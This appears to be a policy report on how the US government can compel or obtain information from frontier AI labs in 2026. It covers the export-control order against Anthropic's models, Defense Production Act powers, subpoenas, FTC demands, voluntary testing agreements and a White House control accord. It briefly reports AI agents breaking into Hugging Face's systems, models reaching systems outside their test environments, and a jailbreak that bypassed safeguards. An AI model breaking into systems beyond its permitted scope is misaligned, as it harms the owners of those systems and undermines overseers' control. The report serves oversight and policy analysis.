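Acting on an outside report was not a mistake in itself. A lab may overlook a flaw or play it down, and Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. But Amazon could describe only what its researchers had managed to do. Officials needed comparisons with other models to learn how unusual this was, and Anthropic's records to learn whether anyone had misused the technique.

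### The exclusion of foreign employees

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, who lost access to the models on 12 June. According to Harvard Law Review, the definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful residents, so many immigrants on the staff may have been unaffected. Nobody outside the company knows how many people the order covered. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that several prominent employees, including co-founder Chris Olah, were born abroad, but that Reuters could not determine their citizenship.

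Affected employees could presumably still explain from memory how the safeguards worked, but they could not run the model to reproduce the bypass, try it on other targets or test a repair, the work officials most needed from Anthropic that week. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this slowed the talks. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June, so it still had experts who could speak for it.

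The wording also seems to have shut out UK AISI, a foreign government body that had just spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick could have exempted these people from the start. On 26 June he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the meeting on 15 June, and officials also planned meetings with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. By 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts consider impossible for any current model to meet.

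Part of the problem was personal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks said this helped reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

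Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Since Anthropic's view was that the technique revealed nothing dangerous, some of this work may have been done to get the model back rather than to make it safer.

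The government restored access in two stages. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

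In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and inform the government of malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) takes these commitments from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. The detailed terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

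Anthropic's own announcement was more specific about information sharing. The company promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Some of this continued existing work, but the government had now obtained commitments of the kind that Executive Order 14409 only invited labs to make.

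It is still unclear which of these steps satisfied officials. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, the subject of the original order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, so the government had evidently stopped insisting on a nationality rule.

Other labs could infer from the order that the government might restrict their models too. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. In July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose makers did not follow the path in the executive order.

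### Did officials have time to ask first?

Officials had a reasonable case for acting before the facts were clear. Fable 5 was publicly available, and on 12 June they could not know whether Amazon had found the worst the technique could do. Anthropic had spent two months warning that a model with these skills was too dangerous for general release, then declined to pull the public version voluntarily. An unnecessary shutdown makes a company lose customers and revenue, but a successful attack on a bank or power grid could do much greater harm. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi thinks there was no real jailbreak but still believes Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

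This argument supports a short suspension while both sides examined the evidence. It does little to justify withholding the evidence from the lab, since forwarding a report takes minutes. An earlier post in the same series, *The Once and Future Fable #2*, points out that the White House heard from Amazon and then waited overnight before trying to reach Amodei. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had already confirmed that other public models could do what the report described. Officials could have asked for that comparison, or had CAISI make it, before sending the letter.

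Urgency does not explain the nationality rule either. As written, the order left American criminals free to use the jailbreak while it took Mythos 5 away from foreign organizations that were using it for defence. It cut off all users only because Anthropic could not distinguish them by nationality. A direct request to suspend Fable 5 for a few days would have suited the stated danger better, and officials say they made one and Anthropic refused. Whether that refusal was reasonable depends largely on how much officials had told the company before it refused. The four House members put that question to Lutnick and asked for an answer by 26 June.

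## What can US law force a lab to hand over?

The export-control order of June 2026 stopped Anthropic from supplying two models, but it did not require the company to give officials any information. Other federal laws can compel disclosure, although Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind. The federal government has imposed a general reporting duty on the labs only once, for about a year.

### The reporting duty of 2024

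President Joe Biden created the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

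Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

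BIS, the Commerce Department office that later handled the Anthropic order, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, almost three months after Biden signed. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* called this the first formal program of its kind and reported that Commerce would not name the companies it covered. The companies did not yet have a common standard for their tests, according to *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, so officials may have found the results hard to compare.

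BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that almost no model then in use had taken 10^26 operations to train. The duty therefore mostly covered models that the labs had not finished.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

A president needs legal authority to make a private company answer questions. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). The president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony from any person.

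Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large lab could easily pay the fine, but its executives would presumably take the risk of prison seriously.

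Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that a company has handed over and asked to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The section has no express rule on when one agency may pass the information to another, so it is unclear how easily the NSA could see what BIS had collected.

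It is also unclear whether "property" includes a trained model. If it does, officials could argue that inspecting a model means running tests on it.

### What the proposed rule would have added

On 11 September, BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reporting quarterly. A company would have told BIS about any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.

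This proposed schedule suited planning better than emergencies. Suppose a lab sent its notice on 15 April, answered the questions by the end of May, and found in early June that its model could design a pathogen. Its next notice would have been due on 15 July, and BIS might not have had the details until August. BIS could have sent a separate demand in June, but only if it had a reason to ask.

The questions would at least have been broad. They would have covered the subjects in Biden's order and other "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This breadth could have narrowed the gap that Wasil and colleagues found for abilities noticed outside formal tests.

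Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. The revocation left section 705 in place, so Trump or a later president could order a similar survey.

However, most of the Act's powers expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extends them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). When they lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority over a company's other work. The power to demand information may last longer, because section 705 provides for it to continue for two years after the Act ends. But a note in the U.S. Code refers readers to the Act's general sunset clause for the termination of section 705 too, so a lab could dispute this.

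Congress has also repaired lapses in the Defense Production Act afterwards, for example by making a renewal retroactive to close a gap of almost ten months in 1990 and 1991 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*).

### Was this a proper use of the Act?

The order did not let Commerce approve or block a model, though industry groups complained in 2024 that a government review process would slow innovation. BIS estimated the paperwork under its proposed rule at 5,000 hours a year for all the new respondents combined, which is a small burden for companies of this size.

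The objection about purpose is harder to answer. Section 705 exists to help the government administer the Act and study whether US industry can support national defense. But Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public". A lab could have argued that Commerce was using an industrial survey to regulate product safety.

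BIS tried to answer this objection by linking each category of information to defense. It wrote that manufacturers of military aircraft, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment already use AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS wanted the results of dangerous-capability tests so it could prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models.

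This reasoning is convincing for reliability and security. It is weaker for a test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, where the main worry is public safety. Even there, the government could answer that the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that presidents have stretched the Act into a general tool of economic intervention under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. But Congress did much of the expanding itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists a broader definition of national defense among Congress's changes to the law. Grabow also criticizes the use of the Act to subsidize favored industries, but a reporting duty does not do this. The power to demand information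 also predates the Act. Neenan and Nicastro trace the Act to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, one of which let the president obtain records and reports for its enforcement.

A lab might also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. The government could have answered that section 705 explicitly mentions regulations, reports and records, and that the duty prohibited nothing. No court appears to have decided the matter before Trump revoked the order. The government probably had a good case for a survey of the industry, but it would have had more trouble using section 705 to defend a permanent system of safety supervision.

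### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the company for a different purpose. Defense officials warned that they might invoke it to use Anthropic's products without the company's approval, according to WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), another Associated Press report. When Anthropic let the deadline pass, Hegseth turned to the supply-chain laws instead, and he does not appear to have carried out the threat.

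The Pentagon was talking about an order to supply a product. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Such an order might have given the Pentagon the use of Claude, but not Anthropic's test results, incident logs or training plans. A demand under section 705 would have produced those records, but given the military no right to use Claude in its operations. Officials who can use a model can also run their own tests on it, so a supply order could still give them some information.

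A supply order is also harder to justify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But Anthropic was the only company among its peers that had not supplied its technology to a new internal military network, so the Pentagon evidently had other suppliers.

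The Pentagon might also have needed Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety limits or to rewrite its contract terms. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used the Act for either purpose. Demanding company records is much closer to how agencies have long used the Act.

A House bill to renew the Act, H.R. 7688, would narrow Title I further by allowing supply orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. Under the bill, a president who wanted to commandeer a model because of its hacking capabilities would first have to declare an emergency.

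The Act also allows voluntary agreements under which companies may share information, but the government cannot force them to join. In June 2026 Trump used the Act to let the Pentagon form such agreements with munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Members of Congress usually begin with a letter, which has no legal force. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, in July 2026, House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August. The company provided only some of them, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

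Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation in September. In a letter dated 9 September, he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and produce records of how it handled rogue AI activity, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

Hawley knew that the outside review had gaps. Three researchers, two of them from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. But they could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the agents' attack activity, and OpenAI had redacted many details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Representative Greg Casar also complained, in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, that supervised access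 for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

These requests were meant to inform Congress, which does not run the agencies that respond to an emergency. Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. That information would be more immediately useful to the agencies, but his request gave them no new power to require it. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its own investigation and published report.

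A congressional committee can follow a letter with a subpoena. If the company still refuses, the full House or Senate can seek a court order or refer the case to the Justice Department for criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. Prosecutors may decline to act, and a court fight can last longer than the emergency. Labs also have reason to worry that their information won't stay secret, because members of Congress can make public what they receive, and the Constitution largely protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work.

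The majority party normally controls subpoenas, so Casar and Van Hollen, both Democrats, could not issue them on their own in 2026. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) refers to incoming Democratic majorities in the Congress that starts on 3 January 2027, which would give Democrats control of the committees and their subpoenas and end Hawley's chairmanship.

### The Federal Trade Commission

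The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, can order companies to file special reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. When it investigates a possible violation, it can also issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony.

The agency has used the first power on labs before. In January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors and partners to report on their business relationships within 45 days. Its staff published a report about a year later. That pace was reasonable for a market study, but it would be far too slow for responding to an AI agent that is still inside someone else's network.

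On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. An investigation can start with voluntary questions, so the confirmation alone does not show that any lab has had to hand over records. If the FTC suspects that a lab misled customers about safety, it could ask for the internal test results behind the lab's claims.

National security officials might still not see a lab's answers to the FTC. The FTC may share confidential material with other federal law enforcement agencies only if they promise to use it for law enforcement, and preparing for a cyberattack is a different purpose. The FTC helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, but that does not obviously remove this restriction.

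### Search warrants and grand juries

Criminal investigators can get a warrant to search a lab's offices or copy its servers within hours if they persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. The lab need not be a suspect. Prosecutors can also use a grand-jury subpoena to demand documents or testimony without first showing probable cause. A company cannot withhold its records by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, although employees can refuse to testify against themselves.

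Executive Order 14409 told the Justice Department to prioritize AI-facilitated cybercrime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the department's criminal investigative powers depend on a suspected crime, and a model becoming good at hacking or biology is not a crime in itself. Even if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, it may be unclear whether a crime has occurred, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly.

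Despite grand-jury secrecy, federal rules let prosecutors share foreign-intelligence material, and information about threats of sabotage or terrorism, with national security officials. The serious drawback of a criminal inquiry is that once a lab's staff fear prosecution, their lawyers will probably tell them to stop talking informally to the government. Officials may then lose explanations that aren't written down.

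### Surveillance powers

National security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) are mainly for collecting information about people, including a company's customers, and are poorly suited to obtaining the company's research.

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. A letter to a communications provider yields basic subscriber and billing records, but not the content of messages. To get content inside the United States for foreign-intelligence purposes, officials generally need an order from the FISA court, which must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Both the letter and the order can bar the company from telling the customer.

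If officials suspected a foreign military of using a lab's chatbot to plan cyberattacks, they might use these powers to identify the account and read its conversations, provided the service meets the legal definition of a communications provider. They might also use a FISA order against an employee they suspected of stealing model weights for a foreign government. They could not use a FISA order just to find out what a lab's next model can do.

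Section 215 of the Patriot Act would have come closer, because it let the FISA court order companies to produce almost any business records relevant to certain national security investigations. Congress let that version lapse in 2020, and the narrower law that replaced it covers businesses such as hotels, storage facilities and car-rental firms.

### No duty to speak first

No federal statute yet requires a lab to tell the government, unprompted, that its model has gained a dangerous ability. State laws and cybersecurity rules impose narrower duties, but a lab that discovers such an ability in an internal test is generally free not to tell federal officials unless it has promised to. If it does talk to them, even in a voluntary briefing, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime.

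To use any of the powers above, officials need some idea of what to ask for and whom to ask. In a capability emergency, the lab may be the only one that knows there is anything to ask about, and stronger subpoenas would not solve that problem.

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service found mandatory testing before release only in proposed legislation. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists AI among the likely subjects of negotiation over the annual defense bill. Akin still listed that bill as unfinished on 3 December.

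The table compares the existing tools. The speeds are rough estimates for cases where the lab does not fight the demand in court.

| Tool | Speed | What it yields, and from whom | Penalty for refusal | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Days to months | Records, reports, inspections and testimony from any person, for purposes of the Act | Contempt of court; up to $10,000 or a year in prison, or both | Confidential on request, unless the president decides otherwise |
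| Defense Production Act, Title I | Days to months | A product or service from a supplier, but no records as such | Court order; up to $10,000 or a year in prison, or both | Depends on the contract |
| Congressional letter | Weeks | Whatever the lab chooses to send | None | Members may publish the answers |
| Congressional subpoena | Weeks | Documents and testimony from companies or individuals | Contempt, with up to a year in prison | Members may publish the answers |
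| FTC order or demand | Weeks to months | Reports, documents and testimony on business practices | Court order; fines in some cases | The FTC must protect trade secrets |
| Grand-jury subpoena | Days to weeks | Documents and testimony relevant to a possible crime | Contempt | Secret, with exceptions for national security |
| Search warrant | Hours to days | Evidence of a crime, wherever investigators expect to find it | Agents can search without consent | Often sealed at first |
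| National security letter | Days to weeks | Basic customer records from communications providers | Court order, then contempt | The FBI can forbid disclosure |
| FISA order | Hours in an emergency, otherwise longer | Communications of suspected foreign powers or their agents | Contempt | Classified |

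## What do voluntary agreements give the US government?

No federal statute requires labs to report dangerous capabilities, so officials rely heavily on what labs agree to share. By the end of 2026, the government had three main arrangements with the labs: testing agreements with a Commerce Department centre, a framework for early access to models under Executive Order 14409, and an accord on internal safety controls that six companies signed at the White House. The first two give officials models to test. Neither the order nor the accord provides for labs to notify the government on the day something goes wrong.

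### The testing agreements

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting it test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but CAISI kept testing models for much the same dangers of hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that these three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated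 their older agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 policy document that assigned CAISI the lead on national security assessments of AI models. Meta, which also develops advanced models, was not among these five companies.

Under these agreements, the labs give the government unreleased models to test, often with reduced safeguards. CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations, which is respectable for a small office, but that number doesn't show how long the testers had with each model or whether any result led a lab to change its plans.

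Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware, although some members have drafted bills that would. So a later commerce secretary could presumably close it or give it other work.

### What the June order offers

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June, after the spring's briefings on Claude Mythos Preview, allows the government up to 30 days with a model. A draft he abandoned in May would have allowed 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft would have made the vetting of new models mandatory.

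Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, sets out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is capable enough to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
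4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days count back from the first planned release to partners. Suppose a lab discovers in June that a model in training can break into well-defended networks, and plans to give the model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under section 3, it would offer the government access from about 1 September. Officials would then have a useful two months before the public release, but they might have heard nothing about the model's abilities in the three months before that. If the lab used the model only internally, the 30 days would never begin.

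Section 3 also deals only with access to models. A lab could comply fully without sending officials its own test results, its training plans or the logs of an agent that had misbehaved.

In return, the framework must include "appropriate" terms to protect labs, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government may use what it receives. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a lab worried about leaks would need a separate contract to make those terms enforceable. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target for attackers. It also expects participants to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results.

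The last part of section 3 bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This gives labs only limited protection, because the bar applies to section 3 alone and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those laws when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later, so it did not formally contradict the order.

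According to the Congressional Research Service, the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risk. The criteria concern only cyber capabilities, which leaves biological and chemical risks to CAISI and its agreements. Funding may also fall short, since the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for its new clearinghouse for software flaws.

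Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which mainly covers the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA must also work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

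The memorandum may give officials information indirectly. Analysts who use a model every day will learn things about it that a briefing leaves out, and engineers who help a lab protect its data centre will probably hear about attempts to break in. Neither group is a dependable source of early warning, because analysts usually get a model after the lab has finished it, and the engineers may have no reason to ask what the model can do.

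### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working framework. A White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said they met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also relied on an official for its report that the framework was final.

The order directed the agencies to design the framework with AI developers. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing in early August, when the document was already finished. The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Both accounts could be right if the earlier talks covered only the general approach.

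The White House chose not to publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating lab may still share its model with foreign governments. According to Semafor, people familiar with the framework told Politico that it would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones.

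There is no public list of the labs that have joined, but at least one model has been through a review. Before the framework was final, The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's new model family, Astra, would be the first to go through it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and said the process was productive. He said it was not mandatory, adding, "But we of course did it," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, which took the remark from Axios.

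Astra was a good test case for voluntary agreements. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra took control of a computer after a hardened browser opened a file the model had prepared.

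The federal review's contribution is unclear. OpenAI attributes its delays to its own safety rules and to lessons from the Hugging Face incident, and doesn't mention the government's review in its post. Officials may have found nothing that OpenAI had missed, or found something that both sides preferred not to disclose. Altman's word "productive" fits either possibility. Only OpenAI and the government could say more, and both benefit if the review looks useful.

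In a Semafor commentary, the journalist Reed accepts that secrecy does not inspire confidence, but he doubts that the government's secret reviews amount to much of a safety test, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming. The government would want to keep information about new ways to attack or defend computers private anyway.

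That is a good reason to classify test questions and results, but not to hide who qualifies. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could publish its definition of a covered model and its evaluation criteria while withholding details that would help an attacker. Without the definition and criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved a model on its merits or because its maker had friends in the administration.

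Secrecy can also keep information from the government. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to opt in, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer whose model was unexpectedly good at hacking might not know that it could ask for a review, or what would happen to its model if it did. The large labs are most likely to build such a model first, but other developers will soon build them too.

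A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit in early September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy and complaints that agencies had disclosed very little about how they test the safety of the most advanced models.

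### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

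Under the two-page accord, each company should have four layers of control. First, it monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

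None of these reports goes to the government. The auditor works for the company, and the committee answers to the company's shareholders. An outside auditor may well find problems that a lab has overlooked, but officials will learn of these problems only if the lab or the auditor chooses to report them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common safety standards, and these meetings could help them warn each other.

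The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

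The newly created Super Intelligence Force took over the follow-up. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, told CNBC after its first meeting in October that it had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord and continuing to talk with the labs. The task force also asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

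On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of Musk's xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report based on a White House statement, gives the dates they set:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
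| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone will be able to see by early January whether the six companies have announced their processes. It will be much harder to judge whether the processes are any good, because each company has its own internal standards and no government body is responsible for approving them. The phrase "aim to" also allows the board committee to meet late.

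The meeting touched on one possible capability emergency. According to the White House, participants repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials had evidently learned enough about these discoveries to form a view, but it is unclear how, or whether anyone outside the labs had tested the claims.

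### How voluntary are these arrangements?

A lab can legally refuse all three. No lab appears to have refused a review under the framework, so the best evidence of what would happen to one that did comes from how the government has treated labs in other disputes.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested in mid-June that the order against Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI. In the next case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. Altman called the limited release "bad news" in a public post. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios. Officials had delayed a major product by about two weeks without issuing any order,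 and more than three weeks before the voluntary framework was due.

Conner, who also wrote the list of open questions, makes the fullest case that the framework is "voluntary in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later model. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks that together the steps give the president control over who may release what. Conner worries that the president could use this control to favour a company in which his family has invested, or to give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, but does not claim that either has happened.

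Government contracts are another source of pressure. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials are willing to use contracts in a quarrel with a lab, and Memorandum 11 gives the labs more government business to lose. But the dispute was about military use of Claude, so it doesn't show that officials would punish a lab for withholding information. Officials could also use the selection of trusted partners to put pressure on labs. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the selection could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware.

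The review under section 3 is arguably not licensing, because a lab that skips it breaks no law, as it would by releasing a model without a required licence. Labs also have their own reasons to take part. A government test may catch a mistake before customers do, and a lab that has cooperated can cite this if something goes wrong later. OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it does not resent CAISI's involvement.

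A licensing system would normally give a company published standards, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Labs now face some of the pressure of a licence without these protections. A lab that wants to release a model on time or sell to the government can legally refuse a review, but refusing would be a considerable risk. The accord is closer to voluntary in practice, because nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed its dates.

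Pressure seems to get labs to share information. For example, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks as part of the settlement that brought Fable 5 back. That promise is more specific than anything in section 3 or the accord. But labs may later share less if they start to treat each request as a step towards another shutdown and answer only the question that officials asked.

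### CAISSI's capacity and independence

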